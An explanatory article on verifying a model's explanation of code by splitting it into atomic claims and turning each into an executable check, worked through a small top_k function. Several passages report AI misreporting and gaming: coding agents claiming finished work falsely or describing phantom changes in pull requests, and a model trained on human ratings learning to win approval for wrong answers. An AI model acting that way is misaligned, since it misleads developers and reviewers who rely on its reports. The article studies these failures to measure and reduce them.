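# Checking explanations of code by splitting them into claims and running each claim as a test

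## What it means to check an explanation of code by running it

A language model can explain what a program returns, how it treats bad input, and how fast it runs, but any of these statements may be false. Checking an explanation by running it means splitting it into single statements, turning each statement into a short test, and running that test against the program. The share of statements that pass can serve as a score for the explanation, which developers can use to train a model that explains code.

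A false explanation can read as well as a true one, so a person or another model that grades an explanation by reading it, without running it, may accept a false one. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports that some programmers ask the model to explain its code choices and do no other validation.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a machine-written condition on the output, and asked whether the condition was true of the function. The programmers judged correct conditions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, no better than chance, and felt about equally sure in both cases. A plain-English comment beside the condition did not help overall. Poor comments lowered accuracy compared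 with good ones, and raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5 compared with no comment. Outside programming, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but a false explanation can be consistent.

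Model judges also have weaknesses. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, transcripts of customer-service agents and asked whether each agent had completed its task. No judge scored above 0.65 at telling real successes from false reports of success, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Confident closing messages swayed the judges whether or not the agent had completed the task. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) found that in chat-based programming, model judges prefer longer explanations of code, while people prefer shorter ones.

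Newer models read more carefully but still miss many false or unsupported claims. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 coding agents' reports on their own work and found at least one such claim in 37% of them. They then gave GPT-6 Astra the full work records and asked it to find the claims. It found 60% of the claims when simply asked, and 87% when a procedure directed it to known types of error.

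If developers train a model on readers' grades, the model can learn to please the reader. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward that approximated human ratings. Its accuracy barely changed, but evaluators' approval of its wrong answers rose from 41% to 65%. In the programming half of the study, programs were instead rewarded for passing the two simplest unit tests for their problem. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong programs also rose after training, by 18 percentage points. Running code removes the reward for fluency only to the extent that the tests are thorough.

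### A small function and a flawed explanation

The worked example throughout is a Python function that picks the largest items from a list:

```python
def top_k(xs, k):
    if k < 0:
        raise ValueError
    return sorted(xs, reverse=True)[:k]
```

The function makes a copy of the list `xs` in order from largest to smallest and returns the first `k` items of the copy. For example, `top_k([4, 9, 1, 7], 2)` returns `[9, 7]`. If `k` is negative, the function stops with a `ValueError`, Python's standard error for an argument of the right type but an unacceptable value. A model explains the function as follows:

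> Returns the k largest items of xs in descending order, leaving xs unchanged. Raises ValueError if k is negative. If k exceeds the length of xs, it returns every item. It keeps a heap of k items, so it runs in O(n log k) time. It handles edge cases gracefully.

The first three sentences are true. The fourth is false, because the function contains no heap. A heap is a partly ordered collection whose smallest item can be found quickly. A function can find the *k* largest of *n* items by keeping the *k* largest so far in a heap and replacing the smallest whenever a larger item turns up. Each replacement takes about log *k* steps, hence "O(n log k)", a notation for how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. `top_k` instead sorts all *n* items, which generally takes about *n* log *n* steps. The last sentence can't be judged true or false until someone defines "gracefully".

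The mistake is easy to believe because real functions of this kind do use heaps. The `nlargest` function in asyncstdlib, a Python library, keeps a heap of the best items so far, and its documentation describes the result as equivalent to sorting. A heap version and a sorting version return the same values, so comparing those values won't reveal that the heap is missing, and one has to inspect the code instead.

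### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example for `top_k` |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer | The model that writes the explanation and that the reward trains | The model behind the five sentences above |
| Atomic claim | One statement about a program that can be true or false on its own, with its conditions attached | "Raises ValueError if k is negative" |
| Translator | The model or program that turns a claim into a check | A model that turns the claim above into a call with `k = -1` |
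| Check | Any executable procedure that gives a verdict on a claim | A test, a timing measurement, or a search of the source code for a heap |
| Assertion | A line of code that raises an error if a condition is false | `assert top_k([4, 9, 1, 7], 2) == [9, 7]` |
| Precondition | What must hold of the inputs before a call | Python can compare the items of `xs` with one another |
| Postcondition | What must hold of the result after a call | `len(result) == min(k, len(xs))` |
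| Invariant | A condition that stays true throughout | `xs` has the same contents before, during and after the call |
| Oracle | The part of a test that decides whether the observed behaviour is acceptable | The comparison with `[9, 7]` |
| Property-based test | A test of a general statement on many generated inputs | For hundreds of random lists and values of `k`, the result is in descending order |
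| Reward | The number that training pushes the explainer to increase | 0.75, if three of four checks pass |

Even a plain assertion may not run. According to the Python reference manual, the interpreter generates no code for assertions when a user starts it with the optimisation option. Every assertion would then seem to pass, whatever the program did.

An assertion about one call tests one input, but most sentences in an explanation apply to many. With Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing, a programmer describes a range of inputs and the library chooses which to try, including edge cases the programmer may not have thought of. Course notes from the University of Toronto contrast this with unit tests, where the programmer writes each input and its expected output by hand, and describe uses for both.

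Translation is the hardest step. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) defines the task for a single method, meaning a function that belongs to a larger module. The translator is given the method and a sentence about it, and must produce an executable formula over the method's inputs and outputs that faithfully translates the sentence. The task requires a faithful translation rather than the one authoritative translation because ordinary language is ambiguous.

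Other training methods take their reward from execution without a translator. In *ExecVerify* (2026), an interpreter runs a program and records each statement it executes and the values of the variables at that point. The record supplies questions with known answers, such as the value of a variable after a given line, and a model earns reward by predicting those answers. Free prose has no such known answers, so a translator has to work out what each sentence implies about the program's behaviour, and mistakes in that step can make the reward wrong.

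### The procedure, once through

The invented heap shows how the steps fit together.

1. Splitting the sentence "It keeps a heap of k items, so it runs in O(n log k) time" gives one claim about a heap and another about running time.
2. The heap claim concerns how the code works inside, so a search of the source code suits it better than a test of the output.
3. The translator writes a short script that looks for heap operations in `top_k`.
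4. The script runs, finds only a call to `sorted`, and fails the claim.
5. The failure lowers the reward that the explainer receives for the explanation.

A close relative of this procedure is document testing, in which tests generated from a code comment show whether the comment is accurate.

### Describing the code and fulfilling its purpose

Claim-by-claim checking determines whether an explanation matches what the code does, but not whether the code does what its author wanted.

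In ordinary testing, a failed assertion counts against the program, because the tester trusts the description of what the program should do. When the test checks an explanation, the failure counts against the explanation's claim instead. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, sort oracles by what one would cite to defend a verdict. An oracle can rest on a specification, which explicitly describes the intended behaviour. It can also rest on the existing code, in which case it accepts whatever the code currently does and will not catch a bug that is already there. Checking an explanation has the same limitation by design, because it tests only whether the explanation matches what the code does.

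Suppose the author of `top_k` wanted the largest *distinct* values. The call `top_k([5, 5, 3], 2)` returns `[5, 5]`, which would then be a bug. The sentence "Returns the k largest items of xs in descending order" should still pass, because it describes what the code does. The heap sentence should fail even if the function does exactly what its author wanted.

Yang and colleagues found the same separation in agents' reports about their own work. One agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch to the project's servers and reported "Done". The report was false even though the tests had passed, because the agent had pushed to a different branch from the one the user needed. Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the report and the task separately, since an agent can also report honestly on unfinished work.

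### How often descriptions and code disagree

A small but consistent share of agents' statements about code is false. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) found that 13.5% of coding agents' claims about existing code were false, and most of those errors misstated what the code does. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, found errors in about 6% of one agent's checkable factual claims and 10% of its explanations of mechanisms. In *SaltBench* (2026), where an agent had to explain its own code in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, 39 of 915 scored sentences (about 4%) were false. The tasks and counting methods differ too much to combine these figures into a single rate.

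The largest sample comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, each with a title and description for the people who decide whether to accept it. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 of them from five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The underlying collection runs from December 2024 to July 2025, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026), so the agents are more than a year behind current ones.

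Gong and colleagues gave each description a consistency score between 0 and 1. The score was a weighted sum of three signals: whether the description's length suited the size of the change (30%), whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed (40%), and whether its language fitted the type of task (30%). They flagged descriptions that scored below 0.61, a threshold they chose using 600 pull requests that two of them had labelled by hand. Against those labels, 74% of the flags were correct, and 55% of the clearly misaligned descriptions were flagged.

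The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. It missed more bad descriptions than it flagged good ones by mistake, so the true share is probably higher. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. By task, it was 4.0% for routine chores, 2.1% for bug fixes and 1.0% for tests and documentation. Yang and colleagues found a rate of 37%, but they counted any report with at least one unfaithful claim, whereas the score flags descriptions that fit the change badly as a whole.

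Gong and colleagues classified by hand what was wrong with 432 partly or wholly misaligned descriptions. In 45.4%, the description included changes that the agent had not made, which they call phantom changes. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% consisted of placeholder or generic text. Five rarer kinds of problem made up the rest. A phantom change, like the heap in the `top_k` explanation, is a definite claim about something that is not there, so a check can refute it, whereas an omission leaves no claim to run.

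Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The flagged ones they accepted took longer, 55.8 hours on average against 16.0. Both associations remained when Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but the study is observational and cannot show that bad descriptions caused the rejections. Much of the gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests and had only 3.4% of those accepted. For the other four agents, reviewers accepted about 62% of flagged pull requests and 82% of the rest. Gong and colleagues also advise reviewers to make sure that the set of changes is not empty, so some of the rejected requests may have contained little or no code, which would be reason enough to reject them regardless of the description.

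Similarity in meaning between a description and a code change mostly reflects a shared subject. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found high average similarity on one common measure, 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people. But when Gong and colleagues used a similarity model to detect inconsistent descriptions, only 8% of the descriptions it flagged were actually inconsistent. An explanation that wrongly says a sorting function uses a heap still has the right vocabulary. It would probably also pass the three-part consistency score, because its length, its subject and the files it concerns are all as expected. Both errors, the heap and the running time attributed to it, are in one of the explanation's five sentences, and finding them requires testing each claim separately.

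## Splitting an explanation into atomic claims

Before the translator can write any checks, a splitter has to turn the explanation into a list of claims. The splitter is usually a language model that follows written instructions. Each claim must stand on its own. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) adds that each claim should be too small to divide further without losing meaning.

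Deciding when to stop splitting is hard. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California and New York. It splits into one claim per state, but a splitter could go on to "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". For code, a workable rule is to split a sentence where one part could be true and another false, and to stop when a part no longer makes sense alone. For example, "the heap has k items" makes no sense unless there is a heap, so the heap and its size stay in one claim.

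### The procedure

1. Drop text that asserts nothing, such as greetings, headings and advice. The prompt in *TriQua* (2026) has a model keep only the sentences, or parts of sentences, that someone could in principle verify, without judging whether they are true. All five sentences about `top_k` stay. "It handles edge cases gracefully" does assert something, though too vaguely to test.
2. Split compound sentences. The first sentence about `top_k` covers which items the function returns, their order, and what happens to `xs`. These are three claims, because a function could return the right items in the wrong order, or return them correctly and still reorder `xs`.
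3. Replace pronouns with names. "It returns every item" becomes "`top_k(xs, k)` returns every item of `xs`". This is easy to forget: the prompt in *DecMetrics* (2025) requires self-contained claims, but its own worked example about an actor includes "The range includes quirky and offbeat roles", which doesn't mention whose range it is. Metropolitansky and Larson do this step before splitting. If readers would probably disagree about what a sentence means, they discard it.
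4. Keep every condition with its claim. Some conditions are in a different sentence. "Returns the k largest items" cannot hold when `k` is negative or larger than the list, and the next two sentences cover those cases.
5. Record the scope. A claim may concern one input ("`top_k([4, 9, 1, 7], 2)` returns `[9, 7]`"), all valid inputs, meaning every input that meets the claim's condition, or the program as a whole.
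6. Label the kind of claim, since a claim about a returned value and a claim about running time need different checks. *AfterVibe* (2026), which extracts yes-or-no questions about code from programming sessions, labels each question as a user's goal, a promise about behaviour, a feature of the interface or an implementation detail. Its prompt forbids vague questions such as "Does the code work correctly?"
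7. Remove duplicates, which would otherwise count the same fact twice. If the explanation ended with "In short, you get the top k values", that sentence would repeat the first claim. Comparing the wording isn't enough. When Metropolitansky and Larson removed exact duplicates from 73,681 extracted claims, 73,229 remained, but a reworded duplicate does the same damage.

The `top_k` explanation yields eight claims. The words in brackets are conditions that come from other sentences of the explanation.

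| No. | Claim | Scope | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `top_k(xs, k)` returns the k largest items of `xs` (if k is between 0 and the length of `xs`) | All valid inputs | Returned value | True |
| 2 | `top_k(xs, k)` returns its items in descending order (if k is not negative) | All valid inputs | Returned value | True |
| 3 | `top_k(xs, k)` leaves `xs` unchanged | All valid inputs | Side effect | True |
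| 4 | `top_k(xs, k)` raises `ValueError` if k is negative | All valid inputs | Error | True |
| 5 | `top_k(xs, k)` returns every item of `xs` if k exceeds the length of `xs` | All valid inputs | Returned value | True |
| 6 | `top_k` keeps a heap of k items | Whole program | Implementation | False |
| 7 | `top_k` runs in O(n log k) time | Whole program | Running time | False |
| 8 | `top_k` handles edge cases gracefully | Whole program | General quality | Too vague to test |

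The word "so" in the fourth sentence also implies that the heap is the reason for the running time. The list omits this causal claim because it cannot be true unless the code uses a heap, and counting it would penalise the same mistake twice.

The splitter should take conditions only from the explanation, not from the code. If it reads the code, it can add a condition that makes a false claim true. For example, claim 7 becomes defensible if the splitter adds "when k is close to n", because log *k* and log *n* are then almost equal. The explanation doesn't state that condition, and a reader would not assume it.

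### What happens when a condition is lost

Claim 5 is true only with its condition. A splitter that keeps only the main clause produces "`top_k` returns every item of `xs`", which is false, since `top_k([4, 9, 1, 7], 2)` returns two of the four items. The check fails, and the explainer loses reward even though its original sentence was correct.

Dropping a condition from a claim can also hide a mistake. Suppose the explanation had included the false claim that `top_k` raises `ValueError` if `k` is zero, when `top_k(xs, 0)` returns an empty list. Without the condition, the claim becomes "`top_k` raises `ValueError`", which would pass a test that only requires some call to raise the error.

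*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) reports the same fault in medical answers. One answer said that the doctors might recommend a specialist if certain tests were rare or uncommon. FActScore, a widely used method for splitting text into atomic facts, produced "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist". This split turned the condition into two factual claims and removed it from the recommendation.

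Huang and colleagues then hand-labelled the claims that several methods extracted from three answers. Of FActScore's 75 claims, 17 had lost a condition or qualifier, 18 were redundant, and only 14 were valid. Their own method uses a prompt with instructions and worked examples aimed at these faults. Of its 39 claims, 4 had lost a condition and 28 were valid. Three answers are a small sample, but the difference is large.

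Metropolitansky and Larson propose deciding how much context a claim needs by writing a second version with as much context as possible, looking up evidence for both versions, and comparing the verdicts. Missing context matters mainly when adding it would change the verdict. This comparison is easy with code because both versions can be run as checks. For example, "returns every item" fails but "returns every item if k exceeds the length of `xs`" passes, so the claim needs the condition. It doesn't need "in Python", because adding that wouldn't change the verdict.

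They also measure whether each claim follows from the source text, and how much of the verifiable content the claims cover. They compared four extraction methods, all using a GPT-4o model, on answers from Microsoft's Copilot. For every method, at least 89% of the claims followed from the text. (The rest include properties that the splitter invented, which matter again once the tests run.) Coverage varied far more:

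| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable details covered | Unverifiable details included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify (Metropolitansky and Larson's own) | 99% | 88% | 11% |
| VeriScore | 99% | 56% | 3% |
| SAFE | 97% | 87% | 74% |
| DnD | 89% | 92% | 81% |

A splitter can therefore look accurate to someone checking its claims one by one and still leave out nearly half of what the explanation asserts. Any false statement it leaves out goes untested.

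### Splitting too finely or too coarsely

The size of the claims changes the score even when every verdict is correct. In the table below, the score for the `top_k` explanation is the share of its testable claims that are true, leaving out the vague eighth claim.

| How the splitter divides the explanation | Testable claims | True | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything testable as one claim | 1 | 0 | 0 |
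| One claim per sentence | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| The numbered claims above | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |
| The same, but claim 5 loses its condition | 7 | 4 | 0.57 |
| The same, but claim 1 becomes five smaller claims | 11 | 9 | 0.82 |

The five smaller claims in the last row are that `top_k` returns something, that it returns a list, that the items come from `xs`, that there are *k* of them, and that no item left out is larger than any item included. All are true and most are trivial. They raise the score from 0.71 to 0.82, although the explanation is the same and still describes a heap that the code doesn't use. Splitting the false claims more finely would lower the score.

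A coarse claim can also pass when the check covers only part of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when a splitter left a statement with several parts whole, the verifier tended to accept it on evidence for only some of the parts. The same thing happens in testing when a translator receives "returns the k largest items in descending order, leaving `xs` unchanged" and writes a test of the order alone. If the test passes, the whole claim is accepted, even though the test didn't check which items were returned or whether `xs` changed.

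Very small claims lose context. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) concludes that neither very large nor very small claims are ideal, and tries checking each small fact again with the full original claim beside it. A translator can likewise receive one claim to test, with the whole explanation for reference.

Huang and colleagues measured how much the choice of splitter can change a score. They ran different splitters on the same 300 medical answers, which a model had produced by expanding real doctors' replies, and had GPT-4o judge the extracted claims from its own knowledge. FActScore extracted about 29 claims from each answer, and GPT-4o judged 32% of them true. Huang and colleagues' own method extracted about 14 claims per answer, with 70% judged true, and VeriScore extracted about 4, with 82% judged true.

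The gap was smaller with a more lenient judge, the medical model OpenBioLLM. It accepted 84% of FActScore's claims and about 95% of the other methods' claims, but Huang and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to mark invalid claims as true. VeriScore's score also leaves out the 44 answers in which it found no claims. A score of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which splitter was used, and rewards for two explanations are comparable only if the same splitter, with the same instructions, handled both.

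### Scoring by sentence instead

Some evaluations of code summaries score whole sentences, which avoids having to decide how large a claim should be. *ReFEree* (Bae, Na and colleagues, 2026) bases its four criteria on common mistakes in 300 summaries by three models. Of the mistakes it found, 35% misdescribed what the code does, 33% added irrelevant or unsupported context, 15% gave a wrong type and 14% gave a wrong name. A model reads each sentence together with the code and related definitions from the same project, and gives the sentence one point for each criterion on which it finds no error. The summary's score is its total points divided by four times the number of sentences.

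To test the method, they had ChatGPT write summaries of 2,055 Python and Java functions, with at least one deliberate error in each summary, and compared its scores with human ratings. The average correlation was 0.46 for Python and 0.48 for Java, where 1 would be perfect agreement. FActScore, which splits summaries into atomic facts and checks each with one question, reached 0.39 and 0.36.

This comparison doesn't show that sentences are better units than claims, because *ReFEree* also applies more criteria and uses more information about the project. Without that information, its correlation for Python fell to 0.40, close to FActScore's. For Java it fell only to 0.44, so the four criteria probably help there.

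A sentence is too large a unit to score when the score is used as a reward. The `top_k` explanation has five sentences, so it can earn 20 points. The heap and the running time are both errors about what the code does, but they are in the same sentence, so the explanation loses only one point and scores 0.95. If the model also objects to the sentence about edge cases, the score is 0.90. Scoring the seven testable claims instead gives 0.71. Correcting the running time but keeping the heap would not change the sentence score, but would raise the claim score to 0.86.

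*Remember Your Trace* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemDocAgent, a system that documents a whole repository (a project's full collection of code) and every function and directory in it. The paper's prompt for extracting claims asks for single verifiable statements about behaviour, parameters, return values, side effects or design, and excludes opinions, vague descriptions and section headings.

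MemDocAgent uses these claims to keep its documents consistent with one another. It selects the claims that mention another documented part of the project, and a small language model checks whether any related document supports each one. If none does, the claim counts as a conflict. A true claim can also count as a conflict, because the related documents may not mention the fact or may word it differently. Of 29 documents that never passed MemDocAgent's verification, 18 were factually correct but had wording that didn't match a related document. Documents can also agree on something false, such as a heap that doesn't exist in the code.

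Bae, Lee and colleagues evaluate the finished documentation by comparing it with the source code. Their truthfulness score multiplies the share of claims that the code supports by the share of content that concerns the code, so true but irrelevant sentences lower the score. With GPT-5-mini as the writer, MemDocAgent scored 0.98 on support and 0.97 on relevance, which gives 0.95. CodeWiki, another documentation system, scored 0.85 and 0.77 with the same model, which gives 0.65. Claude Haiku 4.5 made these judgements by reading, so they have the weaknesses of any model judge.

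Another of their measures does run code. A model rewrites a function using only its signature (its name and parameters) and documentation, and existing tests check the result. This measures whether the documentation is complete enough to be useful, but it scores each document as a whole. It would also miss the invented claim that `top_k` uses a heap, since a version with a heap would pass the same tests.

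### Claims in a coding agent's responses

Leith applied claim-level checking to 678 responses that Claude gave a developer over several weeks while writing a 21,000-line Python tool. A model split the responses into 9,967 components. Leith kept the 6,818 that appeared in a concluding paragraph, a bolded takeaway or a summary table, because readers probably pay most attention to those parts.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol then sorted the components into five categories. They chose the same category 90% of the time. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.80. Kappa with a human's labels on a small sample was 0.80 for Claude and 0.75 for Codex. About two thirds of the components were single checkable facts, and about a sixth were proposed fixes. The other three categories were explanations of mechanisms,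 diagnoses of problems, and intentions and opinions, and each made up less than 8%. Leith did not score the intentions and opinions.

The models gathered evidence by running code, searching it and tracing its history, and scored about 3,900 components:

| Category | What settles it | Accurate, scored by Claude | Accurate, scored by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | The code as it stood at the time | 94.3% | 94.4% |
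| Explanation of a mechanism | The code as it stood at the time | 91.1% | 89.5% |
| Diagnosis of a cause | Whether a fix aimed at that cause later worked | 89.3% | 90.5% |
| Proposed fix | Whether the developer adopted it and it lasted | 79.4% | 79.8% |

The figure for proposed fixes is low partly because the scoring counts a proposal as inaccurate if the developer chose not to adopt it. Without those cases, accuracy is 93.4% by Claude's scoring and 92.2% by Codex's. A human who checked 400 of the verdicts agreed with 93% to 98% of them, depending on the category.

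Well over 90% of the scored facts, explanations and diagnoses were accurate, but errors were much more common per response. Excluding proposed fixes, 23.0% of responses had at least one inaccurate component by Claude's scoring, and 21.6% by Codex's. With proposed fixes included, the figure was 29.5% for both. The true share may be higher, since Leith scored only part of the 6,818 components. A reward that required every claim in a response to be true would fail almost a quarter of these responses.

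In one of Leith's examples, Claude correctly stated that a change had affected nine particular fields, but in the same passage gave the wrong reason why certain other classes were unaffected, naming the wrong one of two decoding routes. Treated as a single component, the passage counts as wrong. Splitting it would separate the true fact from the false explanation. Splitting also helps raters agree. When Leith had the two models classify 50 of the developer's multi-part instructions, kappa rose from 0.70 for whole instructions to 0.79 for their separate parts. These were instructions rather than factual claims, but giving one label to several things is difficult in the same way for both.

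The study covers one developer, one project and one family of models, so the rates may not hold elsewhere.

### Extracting claims or asking for a list

A developer could avoid extraction by having the explainer write a structured list of claims alongside its prose. Each claim's conditions could have their own field, and the claims could go directly to the translator. A fixed list of topics would also require the explainer to make a claim about each one, whereas an explainer that writes only prose can make fewer claims.

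The list of claims and the prose can describe different things. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) produced an extreme case in *Decodable but Not Faithful*. They trained small models to read a program, explain it in prose, and then give a structured answer on each of twelve topics. A separate program supplied the correct answers.

Training also used a second signal. A simple classifier tried to predict the correct answers from the model's internal activity over the words of the explanation, and training adjusted the model to make those predictions succeed. The classifier's accuracy, called "coupling", averaged 98.6% with this signal and 28.6% without it.

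| Claim type | Possible answers | Coupling with the signal | Coupling without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time complexity | 6 | 98.6% | 19.8% |
| Space complexity | 4 | 98.2% | 41.6% |
| Best-case time | 6 | 98.4% | 10.6% |
| Class of algorithm | 7 | 99.0% | 13.4% |
| Loop structure | 6 | 97.6% | 25.6% |
| Key operation | 7 | 99.8% | 9.6% |
| Access pattern | 5 | 97.8% | 9.2% |
| Auxiliary data structures | 7 | 97.2% | 21.6% |
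| Whether it changes its input | 2 | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| Whether it is correct, or what kind of bug it has | 5 | 99.2% | 38.8% |
| Handling of empty input | 3 | 100% | 53.0% |
| Handling of duplicates | 4 | 98.6% | 23.0% |

The model's prose was fluent but described unrelated algorithms. For a selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining item and moves it into place, the model's structured answers were correct, including the O(n²) running time. But its prose described the code as "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave the running time as O(n). It also described a prime number test as a binary search, and a cipher as a palindrome search. In the cases Ananthula and Kumarappan reviewed, the prose gave the right time complexity only about 18% of the time, less than the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

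Increasing the weight of the second signal 10,000-fold made no difference. The signal acted on the model's internal activity and did not reward the model for writing true statements. A model that had already learned English from other text did no better than one trained from scratch.

The experiment shows that a correct list is no evidence that the prose is correct, and that training which never scores the prose can't repair it. It doesn't show that a current model would write a correct list beside a false explanation. The models were tiny by current standards, with at most 124 million parameters in the code experiments. Ananthula and Kumarappan also trained the prose on explanations deliberately paired with the wrong programs, so the mismatch was partly built in.

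This is a reason to extract claims from the explanation instead of having the model list them separately. If developers reward only the list, training may not improve the prose that people read. If the `top_k` explainer listed "algorithm: sorting" and "time: O(n log n)" beside its paragraph about a heap, every entry would pass, but the reader would still wrongly believe that the function uses a heap. Ananthula and Kumarappan suggest using reinforcement learning to reward a model for writing claims that a program scores as correct. This would solve the problem only if the scored claims came from the explanation itself.

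Even Claimify's extraction missed about 12% of the verifiable details in its test. But these omissions are errors in measuring the text that people read, and developers can look for them by comparing the claims with the prose. Extraction can also produce structured output. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025), a model reads another model's explanation of code and rewrites its claims as formal statements, using a vocabulary designed for the specific question.

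A list of claims can still be useful even if it isn't rewarded. The splitter extracts claims from the prose without seeing the list, and a program then compares those claims with the list. If the list for `top_k` contains "returns every item if k exceeds the length of `xs`" and the extracted claim is only "returns every item", the comparison reveals the missing condition before the claim fails a test.

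## Choosing and writing a check for each kind of claim

Once the explanation is split into claims, the translator has to choose a check for each one. Each check in the table could prove a claim of its kind false.

| Kind of claim | Check | Example for `top_k` |
|---|---|---|
| Value returned for a named input | Assertion that compares the result with the expected value | `top_k([4, 9, 1, 7], 2)` returns `[9, 7]` |
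| Error | A call that should fail, then a comparison of the error's type | Raises `ValueError` if k is negative |
| Unchanged input | Copy the input before the call and compare afterwards | Leaves `xs` unchanged |
| Change of state across calls | Several calls in order, with an assertion after each step | None, because `top_k` stores nothing between calls |
| Named function or parameter | Lookup in the code | Has a parameter called `k` |
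| Internal mechanism | Search of the code's structure, or a record of what runs | Keeps a heap of k items |
| Behaviour on all valid inputs | Property-based test | Returns items in descending order |
| Running time | Timing, or counting steps | Runs in O(n log k) time |

### Returned values

A claim about one named input needs one line:

```python
assert top_k([4, 9, 1, 7], 2) == [9, 7]
```

The expected value has to come from the claim. If the translator ran `top_k` and pasted in the result, the assertion would pass whatever the function did. *Doc2OracLL (2024)* examined how Java comments affect the oracles that language models write, and found that stating the return value explicitly helped most.

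The input also matters. With `[9, 7, 4, 1]`, a function that simply returned the first two items would pass the same test.

Claim 5, that `top_k` returns every item if k exceeds the length of `xs`, names no particular input, so the translator has to pick some:

```python
xs = [4, 9, 4, 7]
for k in (5, 100):
    assert sorted(top_k(xs, k)) == sorted(xs)
```

The smallest `k` that exceeds the length is 5, so an off-by-one mistake would show there. The repeated 4 would expose a function that drops duplicates. Sorting both sides limits the check to claim 5. If the translator compared the result with `[9, 7, 4, 4]` without sorting, the check would also test the order, which is claim 2, and a mistake in claim 2 could make claim 5 fail.

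### Errors

A check for an error has to make the call, catch whatever happens, and compare the type:

```python
def error_from(call):
    try:
        call()
    except Exception as e:
        return type(e)

xs = [4, 9, 1, 7]
assert error_from(lambda: top_k(xs, -1)) is ValueError
assert error_from(lambda: top_k(xs, 0)) is None
```

The error type matters because a badly written call can also raise an error. If the translator forgot an argument and wrote `top_k(-1)`, Python would raise a `TypeError`, and a check that accepted any error would pass. The two values of `k`, -1 and 0, lie on either side of the boundary. A function that tested for `k < -1` by mistake would pass a check at -5 but fail one at -1. The last line checks that 0 raises no error. A failure there would count against claim 1, that the function returns a result when `k` is 0.

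*Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (Kang, Milliken and Yoo, 2024) gives an example of a false claim that this kind of check would catch. According to a model-written comment, a method from a statistics library raises a `MathException` when its shape parameter is not positive. The method actually returns NaN ("not a number").

An error claim can fail in three ways, which Tan, Marinov and colleagues (2012), in *@tComment*, separated when they tested Java comments about null, Java's value for a missing object. The method may raise no error when the comment promises one, raise an error of a different type, or raise an error when the comment promises normal behaviour. They then inspected every mismatch between comment and code that their tool reported:

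| Mismatch | Reported | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Missing error | 30 | 22 |
| Different error | 4 | 3 |
| Unexpected error | 34 | 4 |

Most missing errors were real mismatches, but most unexpected errors were false alarms. These false alarms often happened because an earlier call in the test had stored a null value, which made a later method fail even though that method had no bug. So when a check stops with an error that the claim doesn't include, the translator's setup may be the cause.

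### Unchanged inputs and stored state

To test claim 3, the check copies the list, calls the function and compares:

```python
import copy

xs = [4, 9, 1, 7]
before = copy.deepcopy(xs)
top_k(xs, 2)
assert xs == before
```

Two small mistakes would make this check useless. Writing `before = xs` gives the same list a second name instead of copying it, so the comparison always succeeds. Starting with a list already in descending order would hide the most likely fault, which is that the function sorts `xs` itself, because sorting would leave the list unchanged.

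`deepcopy` also copies any lists inside the list, so the check detects changes to those too. The check can raise a false alarm if the list contains custom objects, because Python treats an object and its copy as unequal unless the object's class defines equality.

Claims about stored state need several calls. Suppose a class called `Scores` stored numbers and used `top_k` to report the best ones, and an explanation claimed that `best` always takes every score so far into account:

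```python
s = Scores()
s.add(9)
assert s.best(1) == [9]
s.add(12)
assert s.best(1) == [12]
```

A class that saved its first answer and kept returning it would pass the first assertion and fail the second.

### Names

An explanation may mention a function, class or parameter that doesn't exist. Kang and colleagues found a comment on the method `getOptions` that referred to options added through `addOption`, a method that none of the relevant classes had. Looking up `addOption` in those classes would reveal the error, but no test of `getOptions` alone would.

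The lookup should use the program's structure and not its text. If an explanation claimed that `top_k` has a parameter called `reverse`, a text search would find the word, because `top_k` passes `reverse=True` to `sorted`. Python can list the real parameters:

```python
import inspect

assert "reverse" in inspect.signature(top_k).parameters
```

The list contains only `xs` and `k`, so this assertion correctly fails.

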